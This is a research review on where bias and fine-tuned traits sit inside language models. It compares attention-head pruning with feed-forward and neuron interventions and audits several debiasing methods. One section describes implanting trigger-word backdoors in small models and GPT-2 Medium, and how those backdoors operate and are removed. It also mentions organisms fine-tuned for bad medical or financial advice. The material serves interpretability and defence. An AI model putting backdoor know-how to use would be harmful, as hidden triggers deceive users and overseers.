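*Bias A-head?* uses the SEAT score to measure stereotypes in a model's word vectors, and ranks attention heads by the gradient of that score. It covers BERT, GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and its chat version. In BERT and GPT-2, most heads scored near zero, while a few, scattered over all the layers, scored much higher. The paper also reports that masking a few high-scoring heads reduced the measured bias with little harm to the model's language ability.

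Using SEAT both to choose heads and to judge the result would be circular. Alam credits the researchers with recognising this and also testing the masked models on an independent measure. They masked the heads with the most negative scores too, which should have the opposite effect if the ranking is right.

A further check replaced "women" with "men" in a stereotyped sentence. Attention to the stereotypical word changed more in heads with positive bias scores than in those with negative ones. This supports the ranking, but a head that tracks gender for grammatical reasons might show the same change. The evidence on race is more limited than the evidence on gender because it relies on three pairs of group words and ten stereotyped words.

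*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* tests ROBIN, which subtracts only four directions from each selected head's output. These are the directions in which the output changes most when "he" and "she" are swapped. The pilot study applied ROBIN to 20 heads in each of four small models and compared it with zeroing 20 heads chosen by a similar ranking.

The bias measure uses 1,584 sentences from the WinoBias benchmark. It is the average gap, in percentage points, between the probability a model gives to the pronoun in each sentence and the probability it gives to the opposite pronoun.

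| Model | Gap, intact | Gap, 20 heads zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, 20 heads zeroed | Perplexity, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| BERT | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |

ROBIN did much less damage in every model, never raising perplexity more than 7.2 per cent above the intact model's. The rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so the difference probably comes from how the researcher changed the heads rather than which ones she chose. Twenty is also a large share of the heads in these models, which have only 72 or 144 each.

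The fall in the gap is harder to interpret, because the gap can also shrink when a model gets worse at predicting pronouns. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60 per cent and "she" 20 per cent, a gap of 40 points. If an intervention lowers these to 15 and 5 per cent, the gap falls to 10 points, although "he" is still three times as likely. This is a real possibility here, because the ranking is based on how strongly heads affect pronoun predictions, whether or not they favour one gender.

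Results on a second benchmark, StereoSet, showed no general improvement. After ROBIN, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose by about 1 to 1.5 percentage points in BERT, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2. The study also used the same WinoBias sentences to choose the heads, find the four directions and measure the result, and it reports no random control.

### Refusing to choose between groups

*Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest reductions. The researchers asked models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. Another language model labelled refusals to choose as fair, and answers that picked a group or contained discriminatory content as unfair. Across eight models, about 52 per cent of answers were unfair when the models were prompted to answer directly, and about 9 per cent when they were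 prompted to think step by step.

Han and colleagues suspected that direct answers activate certain heads that step-by-step reasoning leaves dormant. Their method, DiffHeads, looks for these heads in four steps:

1. Collect answers to the same questions with both kinds of prompt, and sort them into fair and unfair.
2. Score each head on each answer by how far its output points in the same direction as a reference vector taken from the answer's first few tokens.
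3. Keep the heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones.
4. Zero those heads whenever the model runs.

The method was tested on 2,516 questions. In the two-turn version, the question and the pair of groups arrive in separate messages. The table shows the share of unfair answers when the prompt demanded a direct answer.

| Model and dialogue | No heads removed | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
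|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | 57.9% | 68.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 31.7% | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | 47.5% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two turns | 83.1% | 85.3% | 53.6% |

Removing the heads lowered both models' accuracy, though Han and colleagues call the loss minimal. Llama's accuracy fell from 86.3 to 82.1 per cent on school mathematics and from 58.8 to 52.1 per cent on a test of general knowledge. Qwen's fell by about two points on each.

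Because a refusal counts as fair, the measure can't distinguish a model with weaker stereotypes from one that refuses more often. It also treats "men" and "women" as equally unfair answers to the question about trust, so a model that picked one of the two at random every time would score 100 per cent. None of the ability tests checks whether the model still gives useful answers to reasonable questions about social groups.

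An earlier experiment by Han and colleagues, meant to show that such heads cause the unfair answers, is also ambiguous. They zeroed heads in Qwen's last layer and plotted the absolute change in unfairness, which hides whether unfairness rose or fell. They write that removing the "unfair" heads increased unfairness, by up to 60 points with step-by-step prompts, whereas the debiasing method needs removal to reduce it.

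### A correlation of −0.950 with length

Alam tested DiffHeads on the same two models, and both again gave more unfair answers with direct prompts than with step-by-step prompts. Qwen gave unfair answers to 80 per cent of questions with direct prompts and 22.5 per cent with step-by-step prompts, and Llama's figures were 77.8 and 16.7 per cent. These figures leave out the step-by-step answers that he couldn't classify, 20 of 60 for Qwen and 24 of 60 for Llama. He then asked whether the head scores measure bias.

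One alternative explanation was answer length. Picking a group takes a few words, while a model that declines to pick usually explains why. Qwen's unfair answers averaged 35 tokens and its fair ones 105. A head that is more active in short answers would therefore score highly on unfair ones, even if it had nothing to do with stereotypes.

To check, Alam calculated two numbers for every head. The first, $F_h$, is its average score on unfair answers minus its average on fair ones. The second, $L_h$, ignores fairness and subtracts the head's average on answers shorter than the median from its average on longer ones:

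$$F_h = \bar{S}_h^{\text{unfair}} - \bar{S}_h^{\text{fair}}, \qquad L_h = \bar{S}_h^{\text{long}} - \bar{S}_h^{\text{short}}$$

Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Nine of the ten Qwen heads with the highest unfairness scores were also among the ten whose scores fell most in long answers.

A correlation this strong could arise whatever the heads respond to, so it does not prove that the method finds heads for short answers. If every unfair answer were short and every fair one long, then $L_h$ would equal $\bar{S}_h^{\text{fair}} - \bar{S}_h^{\text{unfair}}$, which is $-F_h$, and the correlation would be exactly −1. Alam's data were close to this extreme. A randomly chosen unfair answer from Qwen was shorter than a randomly chosen fair one about 88 per cent of the time.

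More checks of the same kind couldn't settle the question, because length and fairness still varied together. Scoring only the first 12 tokens of each answer changed the correlation by about 0.01, after Alam accounted for the answers this excluded. He also varied the persona, an instruction to play a role that encourages the model to pick a group. With a milder persona, the correlation among direct answers strengthened from −0.725 to −0.970. All these results fitted the length explanation.

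### Four prompts for the same questions

Alam separated answer length from fairness by changing the prompts. He gave Qwen the same 60 questions with the original two prompts and two new ones. The verbose prompt told the model to state its choice and explain it in detail, which produced long unfair answers. The terse prompt asked for one short sentence, which produced short fair answers. For each answer, he calculated the score of the same ten heads that the method had already selected.

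Over all four prompts together, length and score had a correlation of −0.758, as the length explanation predicts. Within each prompt, the pattern was different:

| Prompt | Answers | Correlation of score with unfairness | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | +0.780 | −0.679 |
| Step by step | 40 | +0.615 | +0.224 |
| Verbose | 60 | +0.387 | −0.277 |
| Terse | 60 | +0.725 | −0.025 |

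If the heads tracked length, the last column would be negative throughout. Instead it is close to zero for terse answers and positive for step-by-step ones. (The step-by-step figure is the least reliable, because long answers ran into a limit on their length.)

The terse answers are the most informative because their scores differed clearly between fair and unfair answers of similar length, which a detector of length could not produce. These answers averaged ten tokens. Length explained 1 per cent of the variation in their scores, but that is weak evidence on its own because their lengths barely varied. Alam had predicted that the heads would track length, and he reports that the experiment showed his prediction was wrong.

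The choice among the four prompts influenced the scores most, explaining 63.5 per cent of the variation on its own, compared with 51.9 per cent for length and fairness together. The effect didn't follow length. The terse and step-by-step prompts, with averages of about 10 and 384 tokens, both raised the score, while the verbose prompt, at about 165 tokens, lowered it. The prompts differed in wording, instruction position and requested format, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

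This is a problem for DiffHeads because its two sets of answers come from different mixtures of prompts. In Alam's version, 48 of Qwen's 57 unfair answers came from direct prompts, but only 12 of its 43 fair ones did. A head that responds to the instruction to answer directly would therefore score highly for unfairness.

### A stereotype or the name of a group

Keeping the prompt fixed solves only part of the problem. With the terse prompt, the scores followed the fairness label closely, but the label was almost the same as whether the answer named one of the groups. The counts below follow from the figures Alam gives for the 60 terse answers.

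| Label | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The phi coefficient measures how closely two yes-or-no properties match, with 1 for a perfect match:

$$\phi = \frac{47 \times 12 - 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{47 \times 13 \times 48 \times 12}} \approx 0.95$$

Part of this match is automatic, because an answer can be labelled unfair under Alam's rule only if it contains the name of a group. The rest arises because the model, when it has to decline briefly, tends to write that a trait doesn't depend on gender, without mentioning men or women.

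A head would therefore get a high unfairness score if it copied a group's name from the question into the answer, or if it made the model prefer one group to the other. Length and the presence of a group name together explained 53.4 per cent of the variation in the terse scores, while length and the fairness label explained 55.0 per cent. The difference is too small to tell the two explanations apart.

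Alam's result shows that these scores can't establish that the selected heads are involved in bias, but they may be. He suggests measuring the probability the model assigns to fixed answers, or comparing fair and unfair answers to the same prompt, though that comparison would still leave the problem of group names.

### Removing the selected heads

Removing the heads might still reduce bias even if the scores don't measure it cleanly. Alam tested this on 80 new questions with both models. Han and colleagues don't specify which layer the reference vector comes from, so he tried both the last layer and the layer of the head being scored. On each model, the two versions selected ten heads each, with at most three in common.

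| Model | Source of the reference vector | Unfair before | Unfair after | Unclassifiable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Last layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 of 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Head's own layer | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 of 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head's own layer | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 of 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 of 80 |

In the first three rows, unfairness stayed about the same or rose. In the second row, eight fair answers became unfair and no unfair answers became fair, which is unlikely to be chance.

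In the last row, measured unfairness fell by 12.7 points, but 31 per cent of the answers neither chose a group nor clearly declined. Alam excludes any result with more than 20 per cent of such answers. Of the 55 answers he could classify, 32 were unfair. If none of the other 25 were unfair, the true rate would be 40 per cent, and if all of them were, it would be 71 per cent, about the same as before the removal. The removal could therefore have reduced unfairness by a large amount or not at all.

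Alam calls this result breakage, which may be too strong a word. His automatic check for garbled text flagged only one of the 80 answers, though it misses minor errors. Some of the 25 may have been readable answers that his rules couldn't handle. Either way, the study gives no sound basis for counting the 25 as fair.

An earlier set of 100 questions provides clearer evidence of damage. After one random removal, 19 of Qwen's answers stopped counting as unfair, but 14 of those contained errors such as "People from the the north". Excluding the garbled answers eliminated the apparent improvement.

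Changing the prompt had far more effect than removing heads. In a separate test on 61 questions, Qwen gave unfair answers to 97 per cent with the persona, 18 per cent without it and 28 per cent with an explicit instruction to be fair. Removing the selected heads left the rate unchanged. With a neutral prompt, the original 60 questions produced only five unfair answers, too few to use for selecting heads. The method therefore largely targets a tendency to pick a group when the persona encourages it, rather than a stereotype the model expresses unprompted.

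### Random sets and heads for the opposite label

To see how much of any change came from the choice of heads, Alam removed ten random sets of heads from each model, matched by layer to the selected heads. He discarded one set for Qwen and two for Llama because removing them produced too many unclassifiable answers. With the other sets removed, unfairness rates ranged from 64.1 to 100 per cent in Qwen and from 60.3 to 88.6 per cent in Llama.

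Removing one random set of heads from Qwen eliminated all 19 refusals, while removing another turned nine unfair answers into refusals. Results vary this much between random sets, so the single random control in Han and colleagues' study, which raised Llama's unfairness by ten points, is weak evidence that their selected heads were special. Their reported reductions of 21 to 30 points are harder to dismiss, but testing more random sets would show how unusual those reductions are.

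To check that the test could detect an effect, Alam also removed the heads that ranked highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones. This time the behaviour changed consistently. Eight refusals in Qwen and 13 in Llama became choices of a group, and no answers changed in the other direction. Selecting heads with the other reference layer gave similar results, with eight refusals lost in Qwen, 16 in Llama, and only one answer changing the other way.

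These heads seem to help the models decline, so the procedure can detect at least one real effect. But it doesn't separate heads for refusing from heads for stereotyping as neatly as DiffHeads requires. In Qwen, removing the "unfair" heads chosen by the second version also eliminated eight refusals, though several random sets eliminated at least as many when removed. The refusal rate after removing the "fair" heads was well within the random range in Qwen and fell outside it only in Llama.

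Alam also looked for the concentration in late layers that Han and colleagues describe. In his main analysis, the last four layers held about 7 per cent of the difference between unfair and fair scores in each model, roughly half the share an even spread would give. Other versions of the calculation changed the details, but none showed this concentration.

### How far the criticism reaches

One reasonable objection to Alam's audit is that it did not exactly repeat Han and colleagues' experiment. Alam selected heads using 60 questions instead of 2,516, and ran both models in a compressed 4-bit form that might change how individual heads behave. Han and colleagues don't state how many heads they removed, so Alam's sets of ten may be too small. Nobody has checked either of his versions against the original code.

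The small number of questions probably didn't make the ranking of heads random. When Alam split his data in half, the two halves gave nearly the same head scores, with a reliability of about 0.95. The ranking could still differ on the original questions, which cover more topics. The 80 test questions are enough to detect an effect of the size originally reported, which would have halved Llama's unfairness from 71 to about 35 per cent. A reduction of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

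The labels are another weak point. Alam labels answers using written rules that read only the first 250 characters, whereas Han and colleagues used a language model as the judge. His rules agreed with his own blind judgements on 87 per cent of 120 answers, but no second person checked those judgements. Agreement was only 70 per cent for answers longer than 250 characters, and removing the selected heads roughly doubled the length of the answers. Correcting for this made the results look worse for DiffHeads, but his corrections rest on very few examples.

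The other methods avoid some of these problems. *Bias A-head?* and ROBIN compare sentences that differ only in certain words, so the length of an answer can't influence their scores. But a head may respond to the changed word itself rather than to a stereotype about it. Zayed and colleagues score heads by removing them and measuring toxicity, without sorting answers into fair and unfair. Alam didn't repeat this method, and his experiments on prompts and length don't directly apply to it.

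His warnings about damage and random controls do apply. Perplexity on Wikipedia doesn't show whether the text scored for bias was readable, because a model can predict encyclopedia text well and still produce garbled continuations of a sentence about a gay father. Publishing the share of garbled continuations, and the results of pruning ten or more random sets of heads from the same layers, would answer much of this criticism.

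One study outside language models does include a good random control, and it found a small effect. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Replacing the outputs of four heads (1 per cent of the total) with their averages lowered a measure of gender bias by 5 per cent, from 0.381 to 0.362. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 64.3 to 64.7 per cent. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

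The same approach did not locate age bias in particular heads, and neutralising one of the gender heads slightly increased age bias in the "guard" category. According to the study, neutralising a head can also push a model's predictions from one group towards another, leaving it biased in a different direction.

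## Do feed-forward layers carry the trained behaviour too?

Feed-forward layers carry at least part of the trained behaviour in several models. In some of these models, fine-tuning didn't change the attention weights at all. Removing heads can still weaken the behaviour, because heads move the feed-forward layers' output from one token to another.

### Small backdoored models

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, looked for backdoors in whole attention and feed-forward layers instead of single heads. They started with toy models that had three layers, four heads per layer and 338,000 parameters. These models learned to continue positive words with positive words and negative words with negative ones. The researchers then implanted a backdoor by training on data in which 3 per cent of the sequences turned negative after a trigger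 word.

To find out which layers the backdoor needed, the researchers replaced each layer's output with its average on inputs without the trigger. The table shows the share of negative words among each model's ten most likely next words after a positive word and the trigger. Both models' vocabularies had positive and negative words, and one also had neutral words.

| Layer replaced | Two kinds of word: attention | Two kinds of word: feed-forward | Three kinds of word: attention | Three kinds of word: feed-forward |
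|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% | 23% | 23% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 44% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| 3 | 8% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Replacing any feed-forward layer eliminated the negative words in both models. Replacing attention in layer 1 made the output incoherent. In three of the other four cases, replacing attention strengthened the backdoor. In the fourth, layer 3 of the model with two kinds of word, it cut the share from 35 to 8 per cent, so attention played some part. Some of the effect of replacing feed-forward layers may be general damage, since each model had only three of them.

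Freezing weights during backdoor training gave better evidence about where the change had to happen. With the feed-forward layers frozen, a model could still learn a weak backdoor, but training took 50 per cent longer and the share of negative words was 60 per cent lower. Backdoors were strongest when the feed-forward layers could change, especially when only the embeddings and the first feed-forward layer were left unfrozen. Attention was necessary, but its weights could stay as they were in the clean model.

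Lamparth and Reuel also replaced the first feed-forward layer with a much simpler operation:

$$f(h) = \sigma\,(a \cdot h)\,a$$

Here $h$ is the input, $a$ is the main direction in which the layer's outputs vary, and $\sigma$ is a number the researchers chose. With a suitable $\sigma$, the trigger again produced 35 per cent negative words in the model with two kinds of word. Lowering $\sigma$ by 40 per cent removed the backdoor. One direction was therefore enough to reproduce this layer's part in the backdoor, although the replacement made the model worse at predicting text in general.

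The pattern was weaker in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers. Its backdoor made it write toxic text after a trigger phrase, with an average toxicity probability of 29 per cent according to a classifier. Replacing the feed-forward output in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered this to between 13 and 19 per cent, while replacing attention in any one of layers 2 to 8 left it between 23 and 29 per cent. Replacing two feed-forward layers at once lowered it only to 12 per cent.

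Freezing was less informative in this model. Freezing any one of feed-forward layers 2, 13, 16 and 22 during the backdoor training lowered toxicity to 12–14 per cent, but replacing layers after the eighth in the ordinary backdoored model made little difference. A model that can't change one layer may learn a different and weaker backdoor, so freezing shows whether training can do without changing that layer but doesn't establish whether a finished model uses it.

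Yu and colleagues found that attention heads also matter in a larger model, Llama-2-7B, but their head removals don't show whether removing parts of the feed-forward layers would have had as large an effect.

### Pruning heads and neurons for the same bias

*Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of pruning in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers asked the model how much to offer a seller for a used item, such as a car or a chair. They varied only the seller's name, using names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white people. They chose the ten items with the largest differences from a set of 30 and collected 100 answers for every name.

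They measured bias as a standardised mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{X}_{\text{Black}} - \bar{X}_{\text{white}}}{s}$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the average offer for each group and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. Before pruning, the average was −0.59, so the model suggested lower offers to sellers with Black-associated names by more than half a standard deviation.

A head's score was the largest attention weight that any later token gave to the name. A neuron's score was its activation multiplied by its weights and summed over the prompt. The researchers ranked heads and neurons separately for each group of names. They zeroed the heads in the top 40 for Black-associated names but outside the top 5 for white-associated ones. For neurons, the thresholds were the top 40 and 35 per cent.

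They also tested whether the choice of components carried over to other prompts by zeroing only those selected for all nine other items, or for all of nine questions on different subjects. The table gives the average SMD on the ten purchase prompts.

| Prompts used to choose components | Heads zeroed | Neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same item | −0.17 | +0.07 |
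| Nine other items | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.57 | −0.37 |

Neuron pruning removed more of the difference than head pruning in every row. It removed almost all of the difference when the neurons were chosen on the same item, and 37 per cent when they were chosen on other subjects. Head pruning removed 71 per cent in the best case, but only 3 per cent when the heads were chosen on other subjects. The set in the last row combined three subjects, with questions about the hourly cost of medical services, the hours a week to spend skiing and the share of income to save for school fees, although Ma and colleagues describe the row as a transfer from financial decisions to purchases.

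The comparison doesn't isolate feed-forward layers, because the "neurons" include units in the query, key and value parts of attention, although most of the pruned ones were in feed-forward layers. The two methods also removed different amounts. The thresholds select at most 40 of the model's 1,024 heads, about 4 per cent, but at least 5 per cent of the neurons and possibly far more. And the neuron score measures a contribution to the next step of the calculation, while a head can attend to a name for reasons unrelated to race, such as repeating it correctly.

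A similar problem complicates the finding that the effect fades across subjects. A component had to appear in all nine sets to stay in the shared set, so pruning for other subjects zeroed the fewest components, which may explain some of the lost effect. Pruning random sets of the same sizes would show how much.

The small overlap between the sets of neurons does support the idea that much of the bias depends on the subject. Of the neurons selected for a question on another subject, only about 12 to 16 per cent were also in the set for a given purchase. Ma and colleagues conclude that there is no universal "bias neuron", and that companies using a model for a specific purpose are better placed than its developer to correct its bias.

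At least 98 per cent of the pruned models' answers were still numbers within the original range. This check shows that the models rarely gave absurd prices, but it doesn't test any other ability.

### Zeroing up to 40 neurons

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, removed far fewer neurons, all of them in feed-forward layers. They worked with Llama-3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and with Salamandra-2B, a model trained on a large amount of Spanish text. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim" in a sentence about a job applicant. Each neuron's score is the average size of the difference in its activation:

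$$b_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left|\,\mu\!\left(a^{(1)}_{i,p}\right) - \mu\!\left(a^{(2)}_{i,p}\right)\right|$$

where $P$ is the set of pairs and $\mu$ averages neuron $i$'s activation over the tokens of a prompt.

The researchers zeroed the highest-scoring neurons and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some questions are ambiguous, so that the right answer is "unknown", and others contain enough information to answer. A positive score means a preference for stereotyped answers, and zero means no preference. These are the results for religion in English:

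| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Zeroing more neurons didn't steadily reduce the bias. In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons lowered one bias score and raised the other, and zeroing 40 raised both. Martra and colleagues blame the absolute value in their formula, which selects neurons that suppress a stereotype as readily as neurons that promote it. The smaller model's written answers fit this explanation. Zeroing five neurons for race changed a police officer's threat to shoot a Black man into a wish to search him, but it also changed neighbours' confusion about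 a Latino family into hatred.

The smaller changes may be noise. All the ambiguous scores in the table match whole numbers out of 600, which suggests a test of 600 questions. The fall from 5.33 to 3.67 per cent would then mean that stereotyped answers outnumbered opposite ones by 22 instead of 32, which could happen if five answers switched from stereotyped to opposite. The result for 20 neurons in the larger model is harder to explain as noise.

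The paper's abstract mentions 40 neurons alongside an average of 99.49 per cent of general ability retained. But the ability tests on the 1-billion-parameter model removed only 5 or 20 neurons, so the effect of removing 40 on ability is unknown.

In every combination of model, language and type of bias, the average difference in activation was largest in the final feed-forward layer. This may be partly because activations there are larger. If neurons in this layer do affect the bias, their contribution is added after the last attention layer, so it doesn't pass through any later heads. Earlier heads may still supply the information these neurons respond to. Martra and colleagues didn't study attention, so their results can't show whether removing heads would have worked better.

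D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, tested feed-forward layers and attention heads in GPT-2 small, using StereoSet sentences such as one that calls a Hispanic person "dirty" or "clean". He zeroed, one at a time, the 100 most selective values from the feed-forward outputs, the head outputs and the embeddings. The average effect on the likelihood of the stereotyped word was 0.03 per cent or less for each kind. However, he had chosen the values by dividing their activation on stereotyped words by their activation on other words. That ratio becomes very large when the second number is near zero, so many of the chosen values may be unimportant.

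He also trained a classifier to identify the stereotyped sentence in a pair from the heads' outputs. It was right 73 per cent of the time for GPT-2 and 80 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B. Removing about 5 per cent of the numbers in those outputs, the most informative ones, reduced its accuracy to chance. But zeroing such numbers inside the models lowered the preference for stereotyped sentences only from 55.97 to 55.85 per cent in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 per cent in Llama.

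A classifier given only GPT-2's token embeddings also reached 73 per cent. The information was there before any head ran, so the heads may only have been passing it on. A classifier could also do well just by learning that insulting words are usually the stereotyped choice, so the information may not have been about stereotypes.

### A near-constant shift in the residual stream

Some fine-tuning leaves a change that shows on almost any text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two residual streams, halfway through the layers:

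$$\bar{\delta} = \text{average}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h^{\text{original}}\right)$$

They did this for 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Even on unrelated text, the average difference in the financial Qwen model translated into words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments", which suggests that fine-tuning had done more than teach the model how to respond to financial topics. When the researchers added this difference to the stream while the model answered a request for a joke, the model wrote about tripling the risk.

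An AI agent that saw this kind of evidence and could question the models five times identified the general aim of the training for 91 per cent of the organisms. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't see the evidence identified it for 39 per cent.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the shift had any use by replacing only the part of the stream along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's value. In three small models trained on false facts, this worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data. In two of the three, it also improved predictions on ordinary text, as expected if the models had learned to favour their training topic regardless of context.

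Such a shift need not belong to any one head. The residual stream is a sum, so if training leaves the embeddings alone, the shift at a given layer is

$$\bar{\delta} = \sum_{h} \Delta_h + \sum_{\ell} \Delta_\ell$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the average change in the output of each earlier head and $\Delta_\ell$ is the average change in the output of each earlier feed-forward layer. A shift of size 10 could come from 100 components that each add 0.1 in the same direction, and removing one head would then take away 1 per cent of it. It could also come entirely from one feed-forward layer. That layer processes every token, so it can write the shift directly at the token where the model produces its answer, and no head has to bring it there.

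Training a single feed-forward layer can change a model's behaviour. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3 12B to prefer risky or safe choices by adding LoRA to one feed-forward matrix in layer 22, which left every head's weights unchanged. They then compared the vectors that LoRA added at 40 tokens, half from a training prompt and half from an account of the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that nearly all lay along the same line. A single trained vector, added at the last token, worked about as well as LoRA.

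Constant shifts may be less common in biases that nobody implanted. Minder and colleagues found little or no such shift after ordinary chat training, which uses much more varied data. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the shift, though the model sometimes learned the false facts less well.

### How a head can matter without storing the bias

Suppose fine-tuning makes an early feed-forward layer write a signal of 4 for "always late" at the name of a country, where it used to write 0. A later head, whose weights have not changed, gives that name an attention weight of 0.5 and copies the signal to the last token, so it adds 2 to the logit of "late".

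| Change to the fine-tuned model | Head adds to "late" |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Head removed | 0 |
| Head's output copied from the original model | 0 |
| Head's original weights restored | 2 |
| Feed-forward layer's original weights restored | 0 |

An attention head can look like the source of a bias even if training never changed its weights. In that case, removing the head or patching its output eliminates the bias, but restoring its original weights has no effect because they are already in place. This may have happened in the model trained to give bad medical advice, where clean outputs from 17 heads repaired most answers although the LoRA reportedly changed only feed-forward matrices.

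A shift can also change where heads attend. Wang and colleagues trained a Gemma model with a backdoor that made it choose risky options only when a trigger was present. Adding a single vector to a feed-forward layer's output at the last token was enough to produce this behaviour, even though they added the same vector whether or not the trigger was present. They propose that the vector alters the queries at the last token so that existing heads attend to the trigger, whose value vectors already point towards risk. When they restored the original queries at that token in all layers, the backdoor stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary, but it shows how a constant change can produce a conditional behaviour through unchanged heads.

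*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) gives further evidence that attention can direct a bias. It compared two versions of a model that differed in how far hints in the prompt swayed their answers. Copying only the attention weights of the middle layers from one version into the other moved its behaviour 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the first version's, in two families of models. In one family, however, two random sets of layers used as controls transferred about as much, because they happened to include another important layer. The swap also doesn't show which parameters training had changed, since attention weights depend on the outputs of all earlier layers.

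Some trained changes hardly use attention. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's reasoning when added to its residual stream. The vector for the second-to-last layer left attention patterns mostly intact and worked through the feed-forward layer and the unembedding. But a vector added that late can affect almost no attention computation, so one added earlier could work differently.

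### Restoring one type of weight at a time

To separate storing from moving, a researcher can build two hybrids of the original and fine-tuned models. One has the original attention weights and the fine-tuned feed-forward weights, and the other has the reverse. With LoRA, this only requires switching off the additions to one type of matrix. In this invented example, the figures are shares of biased answers:

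| | Original feed-forward weights | Fine-tuned feed-forward weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original attention weights | 10% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned attention weights | 20% | 70% |

Restoring the original attention weights leaves (60 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 83 per cent, of the trained change, while restoring the original feed-forward weights leaves 17 per cent. Most of the bias therefore comes from changes to the feed-forward weights. The researcher can then remove heads from the model with restored attention weights. If the bias disappears but the model keeps its general ability, those heads are moving or responding to a signal that they weren't trained to produce.

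The two effects won't always be additive. If both hybrids gave 10 per cent biased answers, the bias would need both changes together. If both gave 70 per cent, either change alone would be enough. Fine-tuning can also alter embeddings or normalisation weights, and testing those changes requires separate hybrids.

The same idea works for single components. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a method that copies one head's or neuron's fine-tuned weights into the original model and measures how much of a chosen difference between the two models' internal states this reproduces. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) exchanges weights at particular tokens to find where a model retrieves facts it learned in fine-tuning. Copying a residual stream from one model to another can't isolate a component's effect, because the stream contains the output of every earlier component. Exchanging weights lets the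 other model's version of a component act on the same stream.

Attention heads can also store what they learn. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compares copying a head's output with transplanting its query, key, value and output weights, after which the head computes a new output from the receiving model's own residual stream. Transplanting weights from a later stage of training into earlier versions of a language model changed the logit difference from negative to positive in every version. The experiment tested an ability that develops during pre-training, not an implanted bias, but the same kind of transplant could test the heads that earlier studies identified by removal or patching.

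## Does a biased model need all the heads of its architecture?

A biased model probably doesn't need all its attention heads, but no published study seems to have tested this directly for a fine-tuned trait that appears without a trigger. In the closest experiments, researchers removed about half the heads from backdoored models, or from a small model with ordinary gender bias, and much of the bias remained. A fine-tuned trait would probably survive similar pruning, but this is an inference from those results.

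### A few important heads and hundreds of untested ones

Some of the clearest effects came from changing a small share of a model's heads:

| Experiment | Heads changed | Share of the model's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Qwen2.5-3B, outputs replaced | 5 of 576 | 0.9% |
| Bad medical advice in Qwen2.5-7B, outputs replaced | 17 of 784 | 2.2% |
| Backdoors in Llama-2-7B, heads zeroed | 32 of 1,024 | 3.1% |

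The other heads remained active throughout, so these results don't mean that a bias needs only 2 or 3 per cent of the heads.

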